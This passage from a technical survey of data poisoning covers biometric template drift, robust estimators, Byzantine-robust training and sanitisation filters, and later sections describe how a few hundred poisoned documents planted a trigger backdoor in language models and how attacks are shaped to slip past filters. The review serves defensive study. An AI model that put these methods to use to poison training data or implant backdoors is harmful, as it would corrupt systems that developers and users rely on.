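In this test the victim supplied none of the updates during the attack. If the victim had supplied some, the ceiling for the mean would apply, and an attacker would need at least half of all updates to move the template one radius. But Biggio and colleagues had set the update threshold so strictly that, for most users, the system never updated on their own images. A strict threshold shortens each of the attacker's steps, but it can also exclude the user's own images, which would otherwise limit the attack.

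A year later, the same group reported in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) that the attack also works when the system stores several templates per person, when it uses other matching methods, and when the attacker knows less. *LOPA*, an attack on self-updating fingerprint systems, relies on a similar drift, which it produces by making small linear changes to the coordinates of the features in a victim's print.

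### Deep networks and printed glasses

By the end of the 2010s, deep neural networks had far surpassed PCA at face recognition. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) attacked these networks and gave the attacker more realistic limits. He has one photograph of the victim, does not know the stored template, and can only stand in front of the camera. A network turns a face into hundreds or thousands of numbers in a complicated way, so he cannot get the numbers he wants by blending two photographs. Instead he wears glasses with a computed colour pattern, and he needs a new pair for each step.

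Lovisotto and colleagues simulated this by editing the glasses into photographs. They used three networks and 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim. The template started with ten images and never discarded any. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. The table gives the success rates for one of the networks, FaceNet, when the attacker knows the network.

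| How the system compares a new face | After 1 sample | After 3 samples | After 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of stored images | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With an average that favours recent images | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| With the nearest stored image | 40% | 93% | 95% |

In the first row, the template is a mean that never discards a sample, so the logarithmic law limits every attack on it, including one that uses glasses. Adding ten accepted samples to ten honest ones can move the mean by at most 0.67 radii. Attackers succeeded so often because different people's faces were close together relative to the acceptance radius and because the template held only ten images.

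Under the nearest-image rule, the system accepts a face that is close to any stored image, so each accepted sample can extend the accepted region by a full radius, however many honest images the template contains. An attacker therefore needs about one sample per radius of displacement. Honest images cannot shift the region back, because the system neither averages images nor removes them from the template. The argument for a ceiling on displacement therefore fails.

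The attackers in this experiment may have used more samples than necessary, since there is no proof that any other sequence would be slower or faster. They chose each pair of glasses using a rule of thumb, fitted on ten other pairs of people, that estimates whether the system will accept the sample. The system accepted about four in five of these samples. When the attackers had to plan on one network and attack another, their success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5 and 30%, usually because they never produced a sample that the system accepted.

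### Looking at the direction of updates

The false alarm limit that protects a sphere detector does little here, because the system in these experiments kept accepting the victim almost as often as before. A phone also has no separate, trusted set of its owner's images for measuring false alarms.

Lovisotto and colleagues suggest checking the direction of updates instead. For each update, the system finds the vector between the template's centre and the new sample, then computes the cosine of the angle between consecutive vectors. Poisoned samples all lead towards the attacker's face, so their vectors are nearly parallel. Legitimate updates should vary more, although a new beard or sunglasses can also produce a run of similar vectors.

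They compared the attacks with more than 1.1 million honest updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. They set the threshold so that the check missed attacks and flagged honest updates at the same rate, which was between 5.4 and 7.9%, depending on the network. The rate rose to between 11 and 15% for people wearing glasses. At this threshold, the check caught over 99% of attacks at the second sample, when the system still accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time.

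At FaceNet's error rate of 7.7%, about one honest update in thirteen looks like an attack. The system removes suspicious samples, so the template might take longer to adapt to a user's new beard. That is a small drawback if the check also stops attackers who know about it, but these tests used attacks designed without it in mind. The owner's own updates may fall between two poisoned ones, and then the consecutive arrows no longer match. An attacker could also trade some speed for evasion by alternating between directions 45 degrees to either side of his target. Consecutive arrows would then be at right angles, and each sample would still make 71% of the best possible progress. However, he might not be able to control a real face image that precisely, particularly with printed glasses.

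## Robust estimators and how their error depends on the poisoned share (2016–2026)

An operator could use an estimator that distant points barely affect, instead of vetting the data for a mean as the sphere detector does. This works well in one dimension. An attacker who supplies 5% of the points can shift the median of normal data by only 0.066 standard deviations, and he gains nothing when the operator recomputes it. In high dimensions the operator needs a more elaborate estimator. Neural network training adds up thousands of small estimates, and errors can accumulate even when the estimator is good.

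### The median and its relatives

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) informally defines an estimator's breakdown point as the fraction of observations an adversary must control to corrupt it completely. The breakdown point is zero for the mean, because one point is enough, and one half for the median.

Two other estimators average subsets of the data. A trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the points at each end and averages the rest. A median of means divides the data into groups at random, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. The median of means suits unpoisoned data with occasional extreme values, but one poisoned point can distort its group's average.

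Suppose the honest points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker places a share $\varepsilon$ of all points far to the right. Half of all points must lie below the median $m$, and all of those are honest, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(m) = \frac12, \qquad m = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where $\Phi(m)$ is the fraction of a normal distribution below $m$. At 5% this gives 0.066. Moving the poisoned points further out changes nothing, because the median depends only on how many points lie on each side. A sphere detector with a radius of three standard deviations has a ceiling of 0.158 at the same share, more than twice as much.

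| Estimator | Largest shift with 5% poisoned | Poisoned share it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Unlimited | None |
| Median | 0.066 | Just under 50% |
| Trimmed mean, cutting 5% from each end | 0.113 | 5% |
| Median of means, random groups of ten | 0.308 | About 6.7% |

When an attacker controls 5% of the points, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.066, the median's worst case. Two normal distributions whose means are 0.132 apart overlap so much that the attacker can make samples from them look identical by adding the points each lacks. Any estimator then gives the same answer for both, so its error is at least 0.066 for one of them.

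The median can be a poor estimate of the mean when honest data are skewed. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the example of a distribution with density $3x^{-4}$ above 1, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. An operator who uses the median to estimate this mean is off by 0.28 standard deviations even with no attacker, and collecting more data does not remove the error.

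### Why coordinate-wise medians fail in high dimensions

The obvious way to extend the median to many dimensions is to take the median of each coordinate separately. An attacker can shift this estimate by drawing points from the honest distribution, centred at 0, and dropping the minus signs so that every coordinate is positive. This leaves each point's distance from the centre unchanged, so a test based on that distance cannot detect the poisoned points. With 5% of the points, the attacker moves each coordinate's median by 0.060 standard deviations. In $d$ dimensions the errors combine to $0.060\sqrt d$, which is 0.6 standard deviations for 100 dimensions and 6 for 10,000.

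The attacker does slightly better by placing his points far away, which shifts the coordinate-wise median by $0.066\sqrt d$. In 100 dimensions, the median is then no better than a sphere detector. Honest points there typically lie about ten standard deviations from the centre, and a sphere needs a radius of 12.2 to accept 99.9% of them. With 5% of the points poisoned, the maximum displacement is therefore 0.64 for the sphere, compared with 0.66 for the median.

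The Tukey median, which generalises the median by taking every direction into account, is provably robust but hard to compute. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the error of every efficient method before theirs grew with the dimension.

### Filtering by variance

Their method uses a connection between the mean and the variance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the points lies a distance $L$ away in one direction, the mean moves by $\varepsilon L$ in that direction and the variance along it rises by roughly $\varepsilon L^2$. An attacker therefore can't move the mean far with few points without greatly increasing the variance.

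For example, suppose 5% of the points in 100 dimensions sit ten standard deviations from the centre in a single direction. Honest points are about as far from the centre, but their distance is spread over all 100 dimensions, and they are rarely more than three standard deviations out along any one of them. The poisoned points move the mean by 0.5 and raise the variance in their direction from 1 to 5.7.

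The basic version of the filter assumes that honest data are normal with variance 1 in every direction. It works as follows:

1. Remove any points that lie implausibly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, stop and return the mean.
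4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution would put there.
5. Remove every point beyond that distance and go back to step 2.

The cut sometimes removes honest points too, but Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that each pass brings the remaining set closer to the honest one. The method needs at most about $d$ passes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

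The stopping rule explains the error rate. If the excess variance is at most $\lambda$, the poisoned points can have moved the mean by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the error is of order

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

and the dimension has disappeared. If the threshold were exactly $\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, an attacker with 5% of the points would have to keep them within about two standard deviations along his direction, and could move the mean by about 0.10. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so its actual guarantee is looser. It does cover a stronger attacker than the one who faces the sphere detector, since he may inspect the honest points and replace some of them.

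The filter needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ points, ignoring logarithmic factors. The web requests that Kloft and Laskov recorded had about 250 effective dimensions, so at a poisoned share of 5% the filter would need about 100,000 requests. That is a week of the server's traffic and 400 times the window in their poisoning test. If the operator must also estimate the covariance, the filter needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ points, or 25 million requests.

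Real data are also rarely normal. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) showed that the error guarantee extends to sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and ran the algorithms in hundreds of dimensions. If the operator knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error is larger, of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, as Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) note in *Online Robust Mean Estimation*. With 5% of the data poisoned, that is about 0.22 before constants. Speed is less of an obstacle, since *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) reports that the filter takes time roughly $nd^2$ for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, and newer algorithms roughly $nd$, which is about the time it takes to read the data.

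### When repetition adds displacement

None of these estimators uses the previous round's estimate. If an operator recomputes one from all the data in each window, the error is no larger after a hundred rounds than after one, as long as the attacker's share of every window stays within the limit. Yao and Sundaram (2022), in *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption*, design algorithms that apply a modified trimmed mean recursively to a data stream, assuming an upper limit on the corrupted fraction.

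Repetition adds displacement when the previous estimate decides which data the system accepts. The size of the effect is easiest to see if the sphere stays still for a whole window and then moves to the new mean. Honest points average 0 and poisoned points lie one radius beyond the current centre $D_k$, so

$$D_{k+1} = \nu\,(D_k + 1)$$

The displacement after successive windows is $\nu$, then $\nu+\nu^2$, then $\nu+\nu^2+\nu^3$, approaching an upper limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. The terms after the first come from the sphere's movement.

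This feedback persists with a robust estimator if a moving sphere still screens the data. Suppose the operator accepts points within three standard deviations of the current median and then takes the median of the accepted points. At a poisoned share of 5%, the screening makes practically no difference. At 45%, the median of all the data would shift by 1.34 standard deviations and stop, but the screened median keeps drifting without limit, because the moving sphere rejects more and more honest points and so raises the attacker's share of the accepted ones. This unlimited drift begins at a poisoned share of 44.9%, compared with 50% without screening. ANTIDOTE has similar feedback, since it trains only on traffic that it did not flag the week before.

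### A sphere that stays where it is

An operator can stop the feedback by keeping the sphere fixed around a trusted centre. Every accepted poisoned point then lies within one radius of that centre, however long the attack lasts. If a share $\nu$ of the accepted points are poisoned and the honest ones average 0, the mean moves at most $\nu$ radii, and so never more than one radius even if the attacker supplies every point.

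The same rule stops the estimate from following honest change. Suppose the radius is three standard deviations and honest traffic moves permanently by two radii. The sphere now rejects 99.9% of honest points, and the mean of the accepted points stays inside the sphere, so it cannot reach the new honest mean. The guarantee also weakens, because $\nu$ is a share of accepted points. An attacker with 5% of arrivals now supplies about 97% of accepted points, so he can put the estimate almost anywhere inside the sphere. To recover, the operator has to choose a new centre, but taking it from recent unverified data restores the feedback.

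### Training as a running sum

Repetition also matters when a system adds each estimate to a running total. This happens in distributed training, where many computers, called workers, train one model together. In each round, every worker computes a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the model's error on that worker's data. A server averages the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, whether because it is malicious or faulty.

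One Byzantine worker can ruin an average of the workers' messages. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes the usual remedy as a robust rule such as coordinate-wise trimming or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages). Analyses typically require only that the result stay within a bounded distance of the average of the honest workers' messages.

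Errors that are bounded in each round can still add up over many rounds. Honest gradients are noisy because each worker uses a small batch of data. In 2019 and 2020, Baruch and colleagues and Xie and colleagues published attacks that hide a small bias inside this noise. If the model has one parameter, the noise is normal and a median combines the workers' gradients, 5% of workers can add a bias of 0.066 standard deviations per round. Over 100 rounds, the honest noise largely cancels, while the bias adds up to 6.6 standard deviations times the step size. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* similarly splits an attacker's perturbations into a shift of the mean and zero-mean noise.

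What stops the drift, if anything does, is the error the model is trying to reduce. Suppose that error rises like a parabola with curvature $\mu$ around the best parameter value. At a distance $x$ from the best value the honest gradient is $\mu x$, and it balances a constant bias $b$ at

$$x = \frac{b}{\mu}$$

The model's error is then $b^2/2\mu$ higher than it should be. This excess is again bounded, here by the curvature rather than by returning honest points, as it was for the sphere. The bound grows without limit as the curvature approaches zero.

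Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a large class of methods cannot avoid such an error. Their theorem covers every method whose result would be the same if someone shuffled the workers' names in each round. That includes any rule that looks only at the current round, and so the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. If a fraction $\delta$ of workers is Byzantine and honest gradients have variance $\sigma^2$, there are problems on which the excess error remains at least of order

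$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

after any number of rounds, given enough workers. This corresponds to a bias of about $\sqrt\delta\,\sigma$ in the parabola, which is larger than normal noise would allow, because the theorem considers the worst noise with a given variance. Some honest gradients may be rare and extreme but important for the average. Without names, the server cannot distinguish a few workers who send extreme values every time from many honest workers who each send one occasionally.

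### Remembering who sent what

The remedy is to use the names. In the version of Karimireddy and colleagues, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, called its momentum, instead of the latest gradient $g_i$:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ this averages over roughly the last ten rounds, which cuts the variance of honest messages to about a tenth and their standard deviation to about a third, but does not shrink a constant bias. An attacker whose bias was within one standard deviation of the old noise now stands out unless he reduces it.

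They combine momentum with a rule called centred clipping, which has much in common with the sphere detector. The server draws a sphere of radius $\tau$ around the previous round's result $v$. Messages inside count in full, and the server pulls those outside back to the surface before averaging:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

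The server shortens distant messages instead of rejecting them, so honest points outside the sphere still pull it back. In the earlier example with two honest groups on a line, an attacker who supplied 10% of the points moved the mean by 1.12 radii. With clipping, he would move it by 0.12 radii. To push it without limit, he would need to supply more than half of the points.

The tests used 25 workers and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Five workers were Byzantine, except in one attack that used eleven. Without momentum, the attack by Baruch and colleagues noticeably reduced the accuracy of every robust rule, including centred clipping. Momentum generally helped all of them, and with it centred clipping came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. These results are much better than the proof for clipping guarantees, since it covers at most 10% Byzantine workers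 and its error bound has a constant of 4,000.

Kane and colleagues study the same idea for plain mean estimation. In their model, $n$ sensors report in each of $T$ rounds, the same fraction $\varepsilon$ of them is corrupt throughout, and the algorithm must give an estimate after every round. They measure the total error as the square root of the summed squared errors. If the algorithm treats each round separately, an attacker can cause the same error in every round, so the total grows like $\sqrt T$. This is the same weakness that coordinate-wise medians have, because a sensor's reports over $T$ rounds form one long vector and each round is a block of its coordinates.

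Their efficient algorithm uses the whole history to identify untrustworthy sensors. For sub-Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, its total error is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\,\log T$. Over 100 rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 10 and $\ln T$ is 4.6, and over 10,000 rounds they are 100 and 9.2. When all coordinates are independent, a second algorithm's error does not depend on $T$, but the number of sensors it needs grows exponentially with the total number of coordinates.

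All of this depends on each source keeping the same identity from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if different workers can be Byzantine in each round, their impossibility result applies to every algorithm. They suggest registering participants in advance. This is feasible for hospitals or phones, but a web server that learns from anonymous requests has no list of participants, and an attacker can make each poisoned point appear to come from someone new.

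Registered workers may not all take part in every round. If five of 25 are Byzantine and the server picks five at random, Byzantine workers form a majority about once in 27 rounds, and no robust rule based on that round alone can help. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) addresses this by including stored information from absent workers, so that honest workers are always in the majority. Momentum is still standard in robust methods. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) takes the geometric median of workers' momentum for Muon, a newer training method. Its main image tests also use five Byzantine workers out of 25.

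### How poisoned pre-training data degrade a language model

Large language models learn from enormous text collections, and an attacker may control some of the text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ask how much worse a model predicts clean text when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its training text is bad. They trained poisoned and clean models with the same design and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase $\Delta$ followed an approximate power law,

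$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

in which $a$ was not a whole number. It changed with the model's size and with the length of training.

A simple argument gives $a = 2$. If the training objective changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$, the best parameters move by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean error is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it by an amount proportional to the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues prove that only whole-number powers are possible under these smoothness conditions, so a fractional exponent must come from a different mechanism.

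In one regression model with $P$ parameters and $D$ data points, each data point carries information about a single parameter. The sizes of clean points have a heavy tail, with probability $t^{-q}$ of exceeding $t$. The learner cuts off large values at a level $\tau$, and poisoned points carry a false label that grows with $\tau$. A low cut-off discards rare but informative clean points, while a high one gives the poison more influence, so the learner chooses $\tau$ to minimise the total damage.

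The damage depends on the number of data points per parameter. If there are very many, each parameter receives both clean and poisoned points, and the clean points dilute the poison's effect to about $\varepsilon\tau$. The cut-off $\tau$ also removes some clean information, which shifts the estimate by about $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. The damage is the square of the sum of these two effects, and with the best choice of $\tau$ it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

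If there are only a few points per parameter, most parameters receive no poison. But one poisoned point can move a parameter by about $\tau$, because there is too little clean data to outweigh it. The poison then contributes about $\varepsilon\tau^2$ to the average damage, and the lost information contributes about $\tau^{-q}$. Choosing $\tau$ to balance these terms gives average damage of about $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

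| Tail index $q$ | Exponent with few points per parameter | Exponent with ample data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Very large | 1 | 2 |

A smaller exponent is worse for the defender, because damage falls more slowly as they remove poison. At $q = 2$, removing 99% of the poison cuts the damage by a factor of 10 when data are scarce and 100 when they are ample. The smooth argument would give a factor of 10,000. The two exponents are equal at $q = \sqrt5 - 1$, about 1.24, and below that value ample data are the worse case. Simulations matched both formulas for $q$ between 1.5 and 4.

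The ample-data exponent also appears in robust mean estimation. For data with independent coordinates and $k \geq 4$ bounded moments, Kane and colleagues give an error of order $\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$. Squaring this gives $\varepsilon^{2-2/k}$, the same expression with $k$ in place of $q$. The ample-data result therefore resembles an established one, and the result for few points per parameter is more surprising.

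The connection to real language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that training time acts as the cut-off. Training first settles the parameters in directions where the error curves steeply. Later it reaches flatter directions, where a little poison causes a large displacement, as in the parabola with small $\mu$. In their account, the exponent starts near 1, then falls towards 0 in smaller models and rises to a fractional value above 1 in larger ones. The argument depends on a heavy-tailed distribution of flat directions, and they present numerical evidence for this from a model with 168 million parameters. They describe the connection as a set of modelling hypotheses and warn that the observed law may not hold for very small poisoned shares.

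### Why 250 documents can be enough

An attack has nevertheless succeeded with a very small poisoned share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used poisoned documents to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Here the models were meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

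The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about equally strong. The number of poisoned examples also mattered in fine-tuning, when developers adjust a trained model's behaviour. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference for the same model, so the greater learning ability of larger models cannot fully explain the results.

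For a sphere detector, a share of 0.00016% would give a ceiling of less than two millionths of a radius. The difference is that a mean has a single value, which every honest point helps determine, whereas a language model can respond differently to different inputs. If no honest document contains the trigger, the attacker supplies all the training data about it, whatever his share of the whole collection. Honest text then provides little training signal against the response. This fits the finding that continued training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly, although Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that usually follows.

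The attack also needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. Spreading the points out also helps an attacker who moves a mean, though for a different reason.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a small model that makes the contrast with a shifted average exact. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the examples in one of two classes, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and changes their labels. The trigger affects a linear classifier only by shifting the mean of those examples. This tilts the classifier's weights by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. The trigger also displaces a new input by $\alpha$, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. An attacker with a hundredth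 as many poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect.

A model that can learn a new feature instead develops a detector for the trigger. The detector's effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, so the same reduction requires a trigger only 3.2 times as strong. In both cases accuracy on clean inputs is unchanged to first order in $\pi$, so an operator who monitors only clean accuracy would see almost no change.

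Seddik and Seddik call their theory consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of that result. Under their formula, a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed fraction of poisoned examples, so the number of poisoned examples should grow with the amount of clean data. Between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned fraction fell by a factor of about 22. Under the formula, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong for the largest model, but the same kind of trigger worked throughout the experiment.

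## Filtering, drift alarms and attacks that pass them (2017–2026)

An operator can also keep an ordinary estimator and inspect the data before training, or watch the estimate for movement afterwards. Both measures stop careless attacks, but an attacker who knows the check can often choose points that pass it. The harm those points do depends on the data, whether the attacker can influence the check, and how many points the operator examines together.

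### What the filter is fitted to

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious points before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) distinguishes fixed filters, which poisoned data cannot influence, from data-dependent filters, which the operator fits to the mixture of honest and poisoned points that needs cleaning. A list of permitted words for documents is a fixed filter, and so is a sphere that stays around a trusted centre. The retrained sphere detector is data-dependent with a delay, because the points it accepts in one round determine its centre in the next.

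Their learner is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ labelled points to $n$ clean ones and tries to raise the error on ordinary inputs. He has no single target, so test error replaces displacement as the measure of success.

The defence combined two filters. The sphere filter removes points that lie too far from the mean of their own class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line joining the two class means, since that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.

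### A limit on every attack at once

Testing a filter against known attacks gives little evidence of how it will perform against unknown ones. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) added 30% poisoned data to MNIST-1-7, a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens. One version of their attack raised the test error by only 1.1 percentage points, which alone would have made the filter look safe, but a version that kept adjusting to the filter raised it by 7.5 points. The 2017 paper had already achieved an increase of 39 points against similar filters with a different method.

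Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated a limit that covers all attacks. They used the hinge loss, which for a model $\theta$ and an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ is

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\ 1 - y\,\theta\cdot x)$$

The hinge loss is zero for inputs that the model classifies correctly with some margin, and at least 1 for inputs it gets wrong, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate.

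Let $L_c(\theta)$ be a model's average loss on the honest data and $F$ the set of points that the filter accepts. Define

$$U(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Whatever points the attacker adds, the total loss of $\theta$ on all the data, divided by $n$, is at most $U(\theta)$. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the same limit applies to the trained model. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the honest data alone is also at most $U(\theta)$. Every choice of $\theta$ therefore gives a valid upper limit on the damage. For example, if some model has an honest loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any accepted point, then with 30% poison the trained model's honest loss is at most $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.09$, and it misclassifies at most 9% of the honest training data.

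To find the lowest upper limit on the worst-case training loss, the algorithm repeatedly finds the accepted point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that point and on the honest data. These points also form an attack. Training on them gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and with many steps the two limits nearly meet.

This result extends to test error under two assumptions. First, the error on new inputs must be close to the error on the honest training data, which requires enough data and a suitably constrained model. Second, the filter must not remove honest points that strongly affect the classifier. The proof also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the method to compare defences at the design stage, because the calculation requires clean data that an operator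 under attack would not have.

### Resistant images and vulnerable text

They applied the method to MNIST-1-7, to photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), and to IMDB film reviews, which the classifier had to label positive or negative.

| Dataset | Honest training points | Poison added | Error before | Error with a trusted filter | Error with a filter fitted to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
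| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 30% | 1% | At most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 3% | 12% | 23% | Not reported |

The trusted filter used the true class means, which no real operator knows exactly. With this filter, no tested attack on either image set pushed the error above 4%, and the calculated limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. The two digits in MNIST-1-7 are so different that the classifier could fit any point that passed the filter without getting much worse on the rest.

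On IMDB, 750 poisoned reviews nearly doubled the error even though the filter knew the true means. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is positive. Each extra word gives the attacker another dimension in which to place a point without making it look unusual, but hardly increases the distance between the two classes. The calculated limit on the damage was well above what the attack achieved, so a better attack might do more. Part of the gap exists because the limit ignores the fact that a review must contain each word a whole number of times.

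The last column of the table shows the effect of fitting the filter to poisoned data. The attacker placed most of his points in one spot, which shifted a class mean and rotated the slab, so that it accepted points far outside the original one. This resembles what happens to a moving sphere, but it takes only one round because the poisoned points shift the filter before it is applied to them. The attack required a lot of poison, and with 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still calculate a low limit for MNIST-1-7, although the mathematics is less rigorous when the filter depends on the attack.

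### Attacks designed around the filter

Koh and colleagues then tested an attacker with a budget of only 3% against five commonly used filters. They fitted each filter to the mixture of clean and poisoned data and set it to remove the most suspicious 5% of every class.

| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance | Points far from their class mean |
| Slab | Points far from their class mean along the line between the means |
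| Loss | Points that a preliminary model fits badly |
| Subspace | Points far outside the main directions of variation, as in the PCA traffic monitor |
| Nearest neighbour | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Each attack was judged by its result against the filter that limited it most, because the attacker did not know which filter he would face. The test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate e-mails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. It rose from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and barely changed on MNIST-1-7. The limits calculated the year before had already shown MNIST-1-7, and to a lesser extent Dogfish, to be resistant at low levels of poison, which is good evidence that such limits are useful.

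Clustering is one reason the attacks passed. A lone point far from all others looks anomalous, but six points in the same place all have close neighbours. A cluster can also pull the main directions of variation towards itself, and it makes the preliminary model more likely to fit it. Koh and colleagues proved that, for this type of classifier, poisoned points at just two locations, one per class, can produce any model that scattered ones could, if the filter stays fixed and accepts a convex region for each class. Removing exact duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

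The distance and slab filters are harder to fool in this way, because 3% of the data cannot move a class mean very far. Against them, the attacker looks for the most harmful points inside the filter's boundary. On Enron, the attack worked almost as well when the researchers calculated this boundary once from clean data as when they kept updating it. So at 3%, a filter fitted to clean data would not have prevented much of the damage, because it would have accepted the points that caused nearly all of it.

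Earlier attacks, which were not designed to evade filters, failed against these five defences. An operator who tested only those attacks would have concluded that data sanitisation works.

The setup favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the learning algorithm and, in the main experiments, the test data. In the journal version, also titled *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) report that strong attacks remain possible without the test data. Knowing the algorithm mattered more, because the loss filter removed much of the damage when the operator used a different loss function or trained for only one pass. The poisoned e-mails were also word counts that need not correspond to any readable sentence, so a person might have spotted them easily.

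Regularisation, which limits how large a model's weights can become, was a poor defence for these classifiers. When the distance filter was in use, stronger regularisation generally raised the test error under attack. Koh and colleagues suggest that a more constrained model can't fit both the poisoned points and the honest ones, so it loses some accuracy on the honest ones. By contrast, pulling an estimated mean towards a trusted value reduces the maximum displacement.

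### Testing a point's effect before training on it

Another approach is to ignore what a point looks like and measure what it does. Nelson describes a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which he tested on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its user's mail how strongly each word indicates spam. For each new message, the defence works as follows:

1. Draw 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages from mail whose labels are trustworthy.
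2. Train one filter on the training messages and another on the same messages plus the new one.
3. Compare how many spam and legitimate quiz messages each filter classifies correctly.
4. Repeat this with other random draws (three in all) and average the change.
5. Reject the new message if the drop in accuracy is unusually large, meaning more than three standard deviations below the median change for a set of ordinary messages.

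Reject On Negative Impact works very well against what Nelson calls a dictionary attack. The attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of common words, the user correctly marks them as spam, and the filter starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When such messages, with words taken from online discussion groups, made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages, the filter recognised only 47% of legitimate mail. The defence caught every attack message and raised that figure to 95%, compared with 97% with no attack and no defence.

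The defence also rejected about 3% of harmless messages. It is slow because the operator has to train several filters for every message. It may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they look more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam.

A narrower attack mostly evaded the defence. The attacker wants the filter to block a particular future message, such as a competitor's bid, so he sends spam containing the words he expects in it. The quiz messages have little in common with that bid, so their classification hardly changes. The defence rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words and 25% when he had guessed them all. Even when he had guessed them all, 79% of the targeted messages were not delivered as legitimate mail.

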